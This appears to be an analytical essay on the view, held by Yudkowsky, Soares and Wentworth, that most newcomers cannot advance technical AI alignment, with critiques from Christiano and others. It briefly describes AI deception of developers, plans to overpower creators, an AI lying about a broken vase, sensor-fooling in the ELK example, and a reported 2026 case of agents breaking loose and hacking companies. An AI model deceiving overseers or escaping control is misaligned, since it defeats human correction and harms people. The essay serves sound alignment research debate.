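# The pessimist view that most newcomers cannot help with technical AI alignment

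## What the pessimists claim and how the argument runs

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its builders intend. Researchers also use the word for work on present chatbots, but those who worry about human extinction mostly have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do any intellectual work a person can, and superintelligence, which would go far beyond that. In the past several years, student clubs, training programmes and small grants have brought many students and early-career engineers and scientists into the field. A group of pessimists believes that most of these newcomers will not work on the problems that humanity's survival depends on, and would make little progress on them if they did.

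The best known of the pessimists is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's introduction to the subject, *The Problem* (2025), presents AI as an extinction threat. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI for years, wrote the 2025 bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, has written an influential account of why the field ends up working on easy problems. Yudkowsky already held the pessimist view in 2010, when he called the design of a safe AI a "multi-genius-decade sized problem" in a forum thread, *Advice for AI makers*, and recommended finding some fellow geniuses to spend a decade or two on it. In a later paper, quoted in the forum post *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, he wrote that science "scales ludicrously poorly with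 increased numbers of scientists".

### What makes a problem hard

Pessimists use "hard problems" to mean the problems they think people must solve before the first dangerously capable system runs. A problem that takes years of work is not hard in this sense if nobody's survival depends on it. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points about why he expects AGI to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) gives two main reasons why hard problems differ from ordinary engineering.

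One of Yudkowsky's arguments is that alignment must work on what he calls the first critical try. Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build better the next time. But once a system is capable enough that running it misaligned would kill everyone, nobody would be left to learn from the failure. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn a good deal from weaker systems beforehand, but he thinks most of the danger lies in carrying those lessons over to a system where a single mistake would be fatal. Soares (2023), in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, compares this to testing a future dictator, Bob, by first making him mock-dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat Bob up or deny him the job, so his good behaviour there is poor evidence of what he will do with an army.

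The other reason is that some problems appear only in systems that are already dangerous. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its programmers. If this problem is about the median one in order of appearance, he writes, then around half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will appear only after this one. A system will seriously consider overpowering its creators only when it expects to succeed. To solve such problems in advance, researchers would have to predict all of them, reproduce them early in a laboratory, and find solutions there that still work for a far more capable system.

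Soares (2022), in *How Various Plans Miss the Hard Bits of the Alignment Challenge*, illustrates a hard problem with the example of building an AGI that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Nobody wants this outcome, but diamond is easy to define as carbon atoms in a tetrahedral lattice, so the example sets aside questions about human values and isolates the problem of keeping a very capable system aimed at any one goal its builders choose. Soares grants that they could train a system to make diamond-like objects in many test environments. He worries about the moment when its abilities begin to carry over to many new domains, which he calls the sharp left turn. He expects the system to pursue something else at that point, much as humans invented birth control even though natural selection had shaped them to reproduce.

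By contrast, stopping a language model from saying bad words does not count as hard. Developers can measure their progress on it from one version to the next, and Soares complains that AI companies pass the result off as "alignment". He is no more impressed when a model answers moral questions well, since this mostly shows that the model can predict what people want to hear.

The pessimists' main critic is Paul Christiano, who led alignment work at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he accepts that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he accuses Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. The accusation is a little unfair, because Yudkowsky says that weaker systems can yield all sorts of information, though he does discount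 that information steeply. On deception, Christiano replies that researchers can study it in advance. He also argues that the problems hidden behind it hardly change the odds, since failing to solve deception would be fatal anyway and solving it would let researchers study the rest.

That last step works only if the remaining problems appear while mistakes are still survivable. Yudkowsky expects a sharp jump in capability to cause many of them at about the same time. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as intelligence gradually rises. Much of the disagreement about the first critical try is therefore about how abrupt progress will be.

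Events have favoured Christiano on the part of this dispute that can be checked. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), researchers now routinely provoke misalignment in real models in experiments and test remedies on them, and fewer people in the field expect to have to get alignment right the first time. Yudkowsky still does. But *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. People survived those failures and investigated them, which is the kind of learning Christiano had in mind, though none of the failures was a critical try by Yudkowsky's definition. Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field was still doing alignment "on easy mode" because its models were not yet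 really superhuman.

### The argument in four premises

The last seven points of *AGI Ruin*, 37 to 43, are about the people working on the problem. Yudkowsky says young scientists usually start out optimistic, ignore the veterans' warnings and become veterans themselves after enough failures, but with AGI the first major failure leaves nobody to become a veteran (37). He thinks the field of AI safety is making no real progress on its lethal problems. Nearly everyone in it picks problems on which they can appear to succeed and publish, the field cannot tell real progress from false progress, and another billion dollars would mostly produce noise (38). He does not understand the ability to notice lethal difficulties unprompted, or know how to train it into others (39). Hiring proven geniuses from other fields would not supply this ability, because they may have needed quick feedback to do their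 great work (40). Reading his list would not supply it either, since he counts as a peer only somebody who could have written the list unprompted (41). He says nobody has a plan that survives a first inspection (42). In a world on course to survive, he argues, people would have started earlier and would look for flaws in their own plans, and half of those going into string theory would have gone into alignment instead (43).

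Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares nor Wentworth sets the whole case out step by step. Assembled from all three, it runs as follows.

1. A few hard problems decide the outcome. If nobody solves them before the first dangerously capable system runs, progress on other alignment problems will not save anyone.
2. Finding these problems and attacking them takes a rare ability, which nobody knows how to teach.
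3. The field rewards work on tractable problems and cannot recognise real progress on the hard ones.
4. Extra able people do not shorten the work much.

Therefore a typical entrant will not meaningfully help with technical alignment.

The whole argument depends on premise 1. Without it, incremental work on present models would count as help, and it would matter much less who has the rare ability or what the field rewards. Given premise 1, a newcomer can fail to help either by lacking the ability or by having it but drifting towards problems that yield results. Wentworth calls this drift streetlighting, after the drunk who looks for his keys where the light is.

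Premise 4 deals with the few who have the ability and resist the drift. Soares thinks these people mostly pursue their own directions, so their efforts do not "stack", his word for adding up. That limits how much they can shorten the work, but Soares is more hopeful than premise 4 suggests about the chance that the work succeeds at all. He counts three to six people on a kind of foundational research he approves of, and writes that with fifty, one of them might find the idea that leads to solving the whole problem. He would start to think the odds were good if he saw two hundred people pursuing a hundred largely unrelated agendas, each of which would solve a big part of the problem if it worked. So by Soares's own reasoning, an extra able researcher is worth something even if the work finishes hardly any sooner. Premise 4 adds little for the typical entrant, who according to premise 2 is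 not such a researcher. It matters more to funders deciding how much to spend on searching for exceptional ones.

The conclusion covers technical research only. An entrant may also support somebody else's research, or go into governance, where MIRI itself has turned.

### What the pessimists do not claim

Yudkowsky considers alignment possible in principle. He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that turn out to work. But they lack the century of unlimited retries it would take to write that book. He compares the situation to the history of neural networks. For decades, most networks passed their signals through the sigmoid, a complicated and fragile function, until researchers found that a trivially simple one, max(*x*, 0), works much better. Yudkowsky expects the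 builders of the first AGI to be stuck with methods that are similarly complicated and fragile.

His standard of success is also lower than readers often assume. He would accept an AGI that carries out one decisive feat of superhuman engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not require mathematical proof of safety or a machine with perfect values.

He also concedes that "real high-powered talents", especially people still in their twenties who are genuinely interested and have done their reading, are more likely to make a core contribution than "a random bloke off the street". The string theorists in his surviving world make real progress, which suggests he thinks the ability is within human reach. Soares goes further and calls the problem "normally hard". He expects humanity to die because nobody attacked the problem, not because it was too hard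 to solve, and he commends people for trying even when he criticises their plans.

### Three strengths of the claim

"Newcomers cannot help" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the mildest of them is not evidence for the others.

The mildest claim is that most entrants *do not* help, which Soares reports from his own experience. He writes that most new people take up research whose goals overlap little with the hard parts of the problem. Some have plans that miss it completely, some study a local quirk of present models and call that alignment, a few do work that makes AI more capable to stay close to AI development, and very few attempt the hard problems. He makes an exception for interpretability, the attempt to read what goes on inside a neural network. The claim is about what people choose to work on, so premises 1 and 3 are enough to support it, and better advice or different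 funding might change those choices.

A stronger claim, that most entrants *cannot* help, needs premise 2. A researcher who writes as TsviBT, and who spent about a decade on the core problem, comes close to making this claim in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). TsviBT warns readers that "You may not be cut out for this research" and considers raising human intelligence more worthwhile than attempting alignment directly. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) blames recruitment. As he understands it, most entrants come through university clubs for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. These clubs attract fairly standard science and engineering undergraduates, who in his view lack the skill to start making progress on the hard problems. He puts the level needed at roughly that of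 a physics postdoc, though he has only an undergraduate degree himself. That standard rules out most present entrants, but many people outside the field meet it, and Wentworth wants them recruited.

The strongest claim is that *no feasible recruitment* would help. Yudkowsky comes closest to it in his remarks about the wasted billion and about paying geniuses from other fields $5 million apiece. He had not softened by August 2026, when he debated Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, and said he expects the alignment of superintelligence to be "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors" (gustaf, 2026, *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight*). Irving signalled strong disagreement. This claim is the hardest to support because it concerns recruiting drives that nobody has attempted. Yudkowsky's own example of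 string theorists also weakens any version that rests on ability alone. Any remaining version has to rest on how little time is left, or on doubt that funders and institutions could pick the right people and keep them on the right problems.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano agrees with the pessimists that many alignment projects make no progress on the key difficulties, and that relatively few researchers are effectively focused on the technical problems most relevant to extinction. He also agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it in time. This comes close to the mildest of the three claims, but he explains it by people's tendency to work on whatever is most tractable and their lack of concern for the long-term future, neither of which is a lack of ability. He also thinks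 society has put so little total effort into alignment that nobody yet knows how hard it is.

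## Whether the needed ability is rare and cannot be taught

Yudkowsky argues in points 39 to 41 of *AGI Ruin* that the field lacks ability. The ability he finds missing in other people is noticing lethal difficulties before anyone persuades them that the difficulties exist. He writes that he worked out the dangers "using the null string as input", meaning that nobody prompted him. He has little hope of getting real alignment work from people who waited for someone else to persuade them.

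Yudkowsky reports that he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse, and failed. This shows that he has not found a way to teach the ability, which is some evidence that it cannot be taught, but the evidence comes from one person and his circle. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano objects to a similar inference about corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He thinks MIRI's failure to find a coherent formula for corrigibility is little evidence about whether the idea can work.

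Yudkowsky guesses that the ability has to do with refusing to play out scripts, being able to work in a chaotic field, and "security mindset", a term from computer security. While most engineers ask whether a design works, somebody with security mindset asks how it could fail, supposes that an intelligent attacker is looking for the failure, and distrusts any unproven assumption even before thinking of an attack that exploits it. For example, a bank's programmer might check that customers can log in with the right password, while a colleague with security mindset would wonder what happens when somebody phones the help desk and pretends to have lost theirs. In alignment, the attacker could be the AI. Computer security courses try to teach this habit, so if it made up most of the missing ability, at least some newcomers would probably pick it up.

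Yudkowsky's own history also does not entirely fit the phrase about the null string. He has written at length about how badly he misjudged AI in his youth, before he saw the danger. If he had to learn to see it, others might learn too.

### Why proven geniuses might not transfer

In point 40 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky gives three reasons why hiring people who have excelled in other fields would probably not solve the shortage of ability. They succeeded in fields where they could quickly tell good results from bad ones, and they may not do equally great work without that feedback. They also chose fields where others would recognise their genius, even if humanity needed it more elsewhere. And they probably lack the mysterious ability that alignment needs, simply because it is rare.

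The argument from rarity assumes what premise 2 is supposed to establish. It is a fair reason not to expect much from any one genius, but it doesn't show whether the ability is ten or a thousand times more common among geniuses than among other people, which a recruiter would need to know. The argument about choice of field concerns motives more than talent. A physicist who never thought about AI may have had no occasion to, and might be very good at it after a month's reading. Yudkowsky would presumably answer that needing an occasion to think about AI is itself a bad sign.

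His worry about feedback is more convincing, because alignment offers little feedback on the problems he cares about. But some other fields also offer little. String theorists have worked for decades on ideas that experiments can hardly test, and they are the people who make progress in Yudkowsky's surviving world. His worry is therefore a stronger argument against hiring a star experimental chemist than against hiring a string theorist.

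Christiano doubts that Yudkowsky is qualified to generalise about scientists. He finds Yudkowsky's claims about how research works poorly grounded in the history of science or in research experience, and recalls that Yudkowsky wrongly predicted that physicists would prove mistaken about the Higgs boson. That one error makes it harder to accept point 40 on Yudkowsky's authority, though it does not settle who would be good at alignment. Yudkowsky also offers no cases of geniuses who tried alignment and failed.

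Yudkowsky has slightly more hope for a different scheme, in which funders credibly promise large sums to anyone who produces good work, and pay afterwards. Funders would not have to predict who has the ability, but they would still have to recognise good work. Yudkowsky thinks they cannot do that without his close supervision, which he does not have the stamina to provide.

### What follows from nobody else having written the list

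In point 41, Yudkowsky judges people by whether they could have written his list unprompted. He says that apparently nobody else did, although he left it unwritten for about five years. He concludes that humanity still has only one person who can write it.

How much this silence proves depends on how likely able people were to write the list. Suppose ten people could have written it, and each had an independent 5% chance of doing so before Yudkowsky did. The chance that none of them would is 0.95^10, or about 60%. If no such people existed, silence would be certain, which is only about 1.7 times as likely, so the silence would be weak evidence against there being ten. But if each had a 50% chance of writing the list, the probability of silence would fall to about 0.1%, and Yudkowsky could safely conclude that there were not ten such people.

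These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to think the real chance was low. Yudkowsky, the one person who certainly had the ability, put the job off for years, and he admits in his preamble that he tried and failed several times to write a well-organised version. Anyone else who considered writing one would have known that he was the obvious author. He allows that others may have had the knowledge but been unable to write it up comprehensibly, though he is not hopeful about this. He does not discuss whether others could have written it but had better things to do.

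Christiano thinks they did. In his reply he describes the list as mostly rhetoric or teaching, which other researchers had no particular reason to prioritise. He thinks its main contribution is to collect points people had already made, so it reflects mostly on Yudkowsky as a writer. He also thinks Yudkowsky's sense of which ideas matter comes largely from his unusual interests.

Christiano's best evidence is the report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) from his own organisation, the Alignment Research Center. ELK is the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows, even when something has fooled its sensors or the people judging it. He says the report contains at least ten difficulties of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones in *AGI Ruin*. About half of the ten are also in Yudkowsky's list. Christiano considers the other half, if anything, more important,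 because they bear on the alignment methods people might realistically use.

One of these difficulties arises even if the people training the AI never make a mistake. Suppose an AI guards a diamond in a vault, and its developers train it to answer the question "Is the diamond still there?" They can reward correct answers only in cases where they can check the answer themselves. In those cases, an AI could do equally well by reporting what it believes or by predicting what a human looking at the camera footage would conclude. More training on such cases cannot distinguish the two strategies. They give different answers if a thief steals the diamond and tapes a photograph of it over the camera lens, because the AI that predicts human judgements will then report that the diamond is still there. Worse, an AI that understands the world already has a model of how people think, so predicting their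 answers may be the easier strategy for training to find.

This is the kind of difficulty Yudkowsky worries about, and it gives good reason to reject the claim that only one person can find such difficulties. It is much weaker evidence that the ability is common. Christiano is a leading researcher, and he is comparing his own organisation's report with a rival's list. If he and a few dozen others have the ability, it is still rare compared with the number of people entering the field.

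It also matters whether finding the difficulties takes the same ability as solving them. Christiano evidently regards these as separate skills, since he thinks MIRI would probably make no significant progress on most of the problems that established research fields routinely solve. Someone who could never have come up with the photograph example can still understand it and look for a way round it. Yudkowsky is less hopeful about such people because he thinks those who do not know where the real difficulties are cannot tell good work from bad. His warning is fair for people working alone, but it applies less to those who can ask someone with better judgement.

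Nobody who enters the field now can pass the original test, because the list is already public. Newcomers could still try to find and fix flaws in Yudkowsky's analysis. He is sure that it contains some, and he writes that noticing and fixing them takes the same ability as writing the list. But it is hard to say what counts as passing this second test. When the list came out, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger offered five further difficulties off the top of his head. One was that even perfect tools for reading a model's internals could not verify that it was safe unless their users also had access to its training process. Yudkowsky urged him to turn them into a longer list, but added that he had been trying to name more central difficulties. A newcomer could evidently find something new and still fail, if Yudkowsky did not think it central enough.

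### The corrigibility trial

The top-rated comment on *AGI Ruin* claimed that many other people could have written a similar list, and readers asked Yudkowsky why he had never challenged anybody to try. He issued such a challenge, without much enthusiasm, in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (June 2022). He explained that he does not really believe in such tests, because he could not pass many of them himself if somebody else designed them around something they found easy.

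At the time, Yudkowsky was co-writing an online novel in which a fictional civilisation has worked out principles for a limited AI that can carry out a single task without destroying the world. He spent an afternoon writing a 2,169-word instalment that set out these principles of corrigibility. He expected to publish it in a day or so and challenged readers to do better overall before then. As far as he knew, he had invented all but two of the existing principles of this kind himself.

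Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, posted a rough list of fifteen items that had taken him about 40 minutes. Someone replied that it was the best so far. Kulveit thought a capable writer using GPT-3, then a leading language model, could expand it to about ten times its length in a few hours to a few days, but he saw no point in doing so. He readily granted that Yudkowsky was much better than anyone else at writing fiction about alignment, but he thought the dispute was about whether other people could come up with the principles.

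A longer entry, apparently Wentworth's, took one to two hours to think up and another 30 to 60 minutes to write. Its author said he did not know what concept Yudkowsky usually meant by "corrigibility", and was not sure it was coherent.

Christiano explained why he thinks corrigible behaviour is a natural category instead of listing desirable properties. He thought a long list was the wrong way to approach the subject, and guessed that the outcome would be a matter of taste, as he thought it was with *AGI Ruin*. Suppose an AI breaks a valuable vase while cleaning your house. If it tells you, you will rate it fairly well. If it makes a feeble attempt to hide the accident, you will rate it lower. If it secretly buys an identical vase and lies convincingly, you will give it the highest score, because you will never know about the accident. Honest behaviour and successful deception therefore both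 score well, with low scores in between, and Christiano thinks this gap means the distinction isn't arbitrary. Some researchers would find this explanation more useful than any list of safeguards, while others would complain that it gives engineers nothing to build.

The trial had no agreed judge and no scoring, and it seems to have ended much as Christiano predicted. One reader who later compared Yudkowsky's text with Kulveit's and Wentworth's attributed most of the difference to taste and found none of them clearly superior.

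At least two other people, Kulveit and Wentworth, could evidently produce comparable material at short notice, one of them in less than an hour. That counts against Yudkowsky being the only person who can do this sort of work. But both were experienced researchers who already knew how he thought about the subject, and he had told everybody what to write about. The trial therefore could not test whether they would have noticed a danger unprompted, the ability discussed in point 39. It also revealed little about newcomers, because although several self-described amateurs took part, nobody systematically compared their entries with those of the professionals.

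A better trial would have judges from both camps score the entries without knowing who wrote them. It would also ask people to find the flaws in an unfamiliar alignment proposal, since Yudkowsky had already been thinking about corrigibility for years.

### Where able people might come from

Wentworth's account of the missing ability is easier to act on than Yudkowsky's. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, he writes that when physicists grasp the hard parts of the problem, they tend to see ways to start on them immediately, while other people see none. He has in mind the sort of people who attended ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory. He sets a demanding threshold, roughly a physics postdoc, and thinks a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, does not bring comparable general technical skill.

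Wentworth has also made some attempt to train people who fell short of this level, and he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. He does not report how many people he trained, for how long, or how he measured their progress. At most, his experience shows that the ability cannot be taught quickly. A physics postdoc has usually spent about ten years being taught physics, so if that is the level required, universities already know how to train people to reach it, and an able undergraduate could get there given enough time. Wentworth's evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than Yudkowsky's, and whether it counts against a young entrant depends largely on how soon somebody builds a dangerously capable system.

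Wentworth's description of current entrants is also open to dispute. One later reviewer of the essay writes that he is wrong about several things anyone can check, including the technical background of participants in MATS, a training and mentorship programme for newcomers to AI safety research. If they are better qualified than he supposes, either he has set his threshold in the wrong place or something other than a lack of technical skill keeps them from the hard problems, which may be the streetlighting he himself describes. The reviewer attributes most of Wentworth's complaint to a preference for approaches that resemble physics.

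Others object to the threshold itself. One critic, who had given up alignment work, replied to Wentworth that many science and engineering degrees can teach the necessary technical fluency, and that critical thinking does more than fluency to keep people from following the crowd. A reviewer who found much of the essay insightful thinks that researchers with good enough taste can do great alignment work by following their curiosity, without setting out to solve the whole problem. All these views, including Wentworth's, suffer from the lack of an agreed way to tell who is making progress. Wentworth's report that physicists make progress on the hard problems, for example, relies on his own judgment of what counts as progress.

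Some pessimists, including TsviBT, have given up on finding enough able people and would rather make people more able. Yudkowsky has also come to think that people should make themselves smarter before anybody tries to align a superintelligence. This makes sense if the missing ability is mostly a matter of intelligence, but in 2022 Yudkowsky attributed it partly to something else. He expected most of the geniuses in point 40 to lack the ability. Unless it becomes much more common as intelligence rises beyond theirs, enhancement would mostly produce more people like them. Enhancement would also be slow. If it worked by changing embryos, the first people to benefit would need about twenty years to grow up, and governments or companies would have to hold back AI for at least that long.

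## Whether a larger field makes more progress on the hard problems

Even if the ability is more common than Yudkowsky thinks, or recruiters find enough of the few people who have it, a larger field could fail because its members work on the wrong problems or because their work does not accumulate. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth explains the first kind of failure without assuming that anybody is lazy or dishonest.

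### How researchers drift towards easier problems

Wentworth imagines two computer science graduates from a middling university, Alice and Bob, who each get a small grant or a place on a training programme. Alice spends a few months on ELK. She learns why it is hard, correctly realises that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for technical governance. Bob spends the same months on debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. He gets some small results, feels that he is making progress, and gets more funding to continue. Wentworth doesn't think Bob has come any closer to solving a problem that humanity's survival depends on. Funders can see Bob's results, but nobody can easily measure their effect on humanity's chances. If this happens across a field, most people who stay in it will be doing work like Bob's.

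Wentworth thinks AI companies select ideas in much the same way. He describes a chief executive called Sam who wants to win the race to AGI but needs a safety strategy. Sam consults Eliezer, whose views rule out racing, and Paul, whose views might barely permit it. Sam makes Paul's views company policy, and his staff hear a version even more permissive of racing than Paul's own.

Carol, another imaginary newcomer, shows how the drift could begin in one person. While studying ELK, she notices that an AI could tamper with its sensors and make a problem undetectable, leaving its developers with nothing to correct. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without relying on accurate sensors. Wentworth thinks this is the first time she has faced the real difficulty. She sees nowhere to start and goes back to something easier within seconds. Afterwards, she may justify this by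 saying that solving an easier version of the problem is still useful progress, or that her work will help to align near-term AIs, which can then solve the rest. Most often, Wentworth thinks, she never considers whether her work helps, because her friends treat it as useful.

Some evidence for this reflex comes from outside alignment. Wentworth mentions a workshop where participants tried to solve levels of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* on the first attempt. Apparently they very reliably made some simplifying assumption and then insisted that the level was impossible without it. But that doesn't make Carol's reasons wrong. Christiano also expects AI systems to speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous, and he argues for this on its merits. Wentworth's account is hard to test because he says that someone who is flinching will always find another rationalisation,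 so he can dismiss any defence of easier work as one.

He also assumes that most of the field is streetlighting, and refers doubters to earlier essays by him and Soares. His model explains how a field could neglect its hardest problems. But as he admits, the same selection would favour easy work even if easy work were the right choice. The popularity of easy problems therefore does not show that researchers are making a mistake.

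When members of the forum LessWrong reviewed the essay a year later, one gave it +4 points and found its account of flinching insightful. Another, apparently Thomas Kwa, gave it −4 in a review that *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* highlighted as particularly interesting. Kwa accepts that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy, but thinks that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is researchers rightly prioritising tractable problems. He adds that theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones, so most of them must be wrong, and a stubborn researcher can spend years on an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. He guesses that this has been as large a problem in alignment as streetlighting.

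I find the point about stubbornness stronger than the one about tractability.

Tractability is a reason to work on a problem only if solving it would improve the outcome. If premise 1 is true, most alignment work does not meet this condition. The disagreement among theorists is a difficulty even for someone who accepts premise 1, because it leaves a newcomer with no reliable list of hard problems to work on.

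Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, replied that most work in many fields is poor, often predictably so, while a few people do good work anyway. Gao also compared alignment with the study of language, where many academics dismissed early language models such as GPT-2 as shallow imitations of understanding, though those models turned out to be on the path to far more capable ones. Wentworth answered that in alignment the most popular work is poor too, which is a worse sign than a poor average. But he made an exception for interpretability, which he wrote would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. This is a large concession, because interpretability attracts many newcomers, and his objection to their work is then mostly that there is too little time left for it.

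### Whether more money would mostly buy noise

Wentworth's claim about incentives would matter less if funders could tell real progress from apparent progress, because they could then stop paying Bob and look for someone better. In point 38 of *AGI Ruin*, the one about the wasted billion, Yudkowsky denies that funders can tell the difference.

Christiano gives a reason to doubt this in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, writing that in practically every area of research and development, checking a proposal is much easier than coming up with it. He is arguing that people could check alignment research done by AI, but the same reasoning applies to research done by newcomers. A difficulty like the photograph taped over the camera lens is easy to check. It is much harder to confirm that a method would work on a superintelligence, since nobody has one to test it on. The field can therefore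 probably recognise a good objection more reliably than a good solution.

Funders might partly counter the selection Wentworth describes by paying researchers to write up what they learn from failed attempts. Alice, for example, could explain why ELK is hard, which she learned from months of work on it. Several readers of Wentworth's essay wanted researchers to publish their failures so that others would not repeat them. Funders would not need a genius to judge such reports, but they would have to distinguish careful attempts from lazy ones.

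Yudkowsky would prefer that funders pay for good work after it is done. This helps only if the field's judgment improves with time, for example because other researchers have built on an idea or found its flaw. If the field still cannot recognise good work by then, funders will pay the wrong people anyway.

One of Wentworth's readers suggested funding research based on forecasts of that later judgment. Forecasters would predict how much MIRI will like a piece of research in five years, and donors who trust MIRI would fund whatever scored above average. This would take little of Yudkowsky's time, but if MIRI misjudged research, donors would too. Payment after the fact also doesn't cover a newcomer's rent in the meantime, so it suits people with savings or a patient backer.

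### Whether incremental work reaches the hard problems

Newcomers who do incremental work are wasting their time only if that work does not help with superintelligence. Christiano argues that having to succeed on the first critical try does not mean researchers can learn nothing beforehand. He points out that they already have toy models of alignment failures, standards for interpretability that they cannot yet meet, and theoretical questions that they cannot yet answer, all of which can show whether an idea is working. He concludes that having to succeed on the first critical try makes the institutional problem vastly harder, since companies can push ahead without a solution, but has a much smaller effect on the scientific problem.

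He also objects to Yudkowsky dismissing whole lines of research because of flaws in particular versions. Future researchers can choose the details, so a critic has to show that no version they might think of would work. Yudkowsky could reply that this standard protects almost any idea from criticism. Still, the objection is a fair answer to anyone who tells a newcomer that a technique is hopeless because its first version failed.

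The number of people working on the hard problems depends heavily on what counts as working on them. *PSA*, a short forum post from 2026, argued that almost nobody is directly working on the alignment of superintelligent AI. It listed the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, some scattered people at universities or working independently, and probably Sequent, a newly announced organisation. It said that most of the remaining AI safety community does less direct work, such as evaluating what models can do, assessing risks or advising on policy. Its two authors later called the original title unnecessarily provocative and acknowledged that much of this other work also aims at aligned superintelligence, only less directly. They took no position on whether the balance was wrong, and said that neither of them works on alignment.

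One long reply to *PSA* estimated that perhaps a few hundred people do direct alignment work, including those who study how training generalises, develop ways to supervise AI on difficult tasks, or look for misbehaviour in present models. The writer agreed that the field has invested much more in incremental improvements than in methods meant to work at any level of intelligence. The writer also saw a real chance that other methods would break down during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, but thought it would be a huge mistake to conclude that incremental progress doesn't help. Many researchers hope to align slightly superhuman systems first and to keep improving their methods as the systems become more capable.

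The two counts differ largely because they use different criteria for what to include. Another commenter distinguished methods that should work for AIs of any capability from methods that need to work only for the earliest superintelligences. The second kind might be much easier to find, and might be enough if those systems have time to work out how to align their successors. In that case premise 1 could be true and Bob could still be helping, because ordinary researchers could work on some of the hard problems. The list in *PSA* includes some of Google DeepMind's work on debate, which Wentworth used as his example of streetlighting. A critic of the list thought debate clearly would not work at every level of capability. So even people who want more work on superintelligence disagree about what counts as such work.

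In the same discussion, readers argued about how much the builders of the first nuclear reactors had relied on theory. Before any reactor could sustain a chain reaction, physicists knew that the reaction would grow exponentially once each fission caused, on average, more than one other. They could not calculate that average from first principles, so they needed measurements from experimental piles of uranium. Theory let them apply what they learned below the threshold to reactors above it. Alignment researchers have plenty of experiments on weaker systems but no agreed quantity for predicting when a method is about to fail. So even someone who shares Christiano's optimism about experiments has good reason to want more people working on theory.

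### Whether researchers add up

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* measures difficulty in person-years. By this measure, alignment seems harder than developing the steam engine but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and the author guesses that the work is 10% to 20% done. The field seems unlikely to finish before superintelligence arrives, so the author wants to more than double the field's growth rate. But counting person-years makes sense only if different people's years of work add up, and Soares thinks they mostly don't for direction-setters, the researchers who originate lines of work.

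Soares says, for example, that Yudkowsky's and Christiano's research programmes do not help each other, and that adding Wentworth speeds up neither. Adam Shimi does not speed up those three, and Vanessa Kosoy's work does not overlap with that of the other four. A researcher who sets a direction sometimes finds a close collaborator, as Kosoy did, and with good support might work about twice as fast. Soares has tried several times to get people who can lead research to pursue the same direction, and failed. He thinks the range of possible approaches is so large, and useful intuitions about it so rare, that each new person with such an intuition will probably take a new direction. He considers this healthy, and normal for a young field, but bad news if time is short.

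Soares's failed attempts are weaker evidence than they may look. One reader told him that good researchers are not usually good managers, and that even professional managers often fail to make a larger team faster. Another blamed alignment forums, which reward people for inventing their own concepts, whereas academic journals expect authors to build on earlier work. Even researchers who never collaborate can save their successors time by showing which approaches fail. Soares is also talking about people who set research directions, and incremental work is easier to divide, since one team can test another team's method on the next model.

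Soares uses a deliberately crude model to show why it worries him that direction-setters' efforts don't stack. In the model, every direction-setter would succeed, but only after 30 years, so recruiting more of them would not produce a solution any sooner. He acknowledges that real paths differ in length, so extra people would help at least a little.

A hypothetical example shows how little adding independent direction-setters may speed up progress. Suppose each would take between 20 and 40 years to finish, with every length equally likely. With *n* direction-setters, the expected time until the first one finishes is 20 + 20/(*n* + 1) years. That is 30 years for one person, 24 for four, and slightly more than 20 for a hundred. If four people could instead divide the work perfectly, they would need only 7.5 years on average.

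The result in this example depends mostly on the 20-year minimum. One of Soares's readers considered the case where a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, however long the researcher has already been working. If one person takes 30 years on average, four people working independently would then take 7.5 years on average, exactly as if their efforts had added together. How much a larger field helps therefore depends heavily on whether solving alignment takes decades of preparation or mainly a lucky insight. Nobody knows which, and it could be a mixture.

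Averages also don't show whether anybody finishes in time, which matters most for survival. Suppose again that each path takes 20 to 40 years, and that dangerous AI arrives in 25. One direction-setter has a 25% chance of finishing before then, while with four there is a 68% chance that at least one does. If dangerous AI arrives in 15 years, none will finish, however many there are. The same recruits could therefore help a lot or not at all, depending on when dangerous AI arrives.

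The case for recruiting is much stronger if most research paths fail. Suppose each path has only a 5% chance of ever working. If twenty people each pursue a different, independent path, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It would be a mistake for all twenty to work on the same path unless they already knew it was the right one. Soares has a similar hope that one of many unrelated agendas will succeed, though the successful one must still finish in time.

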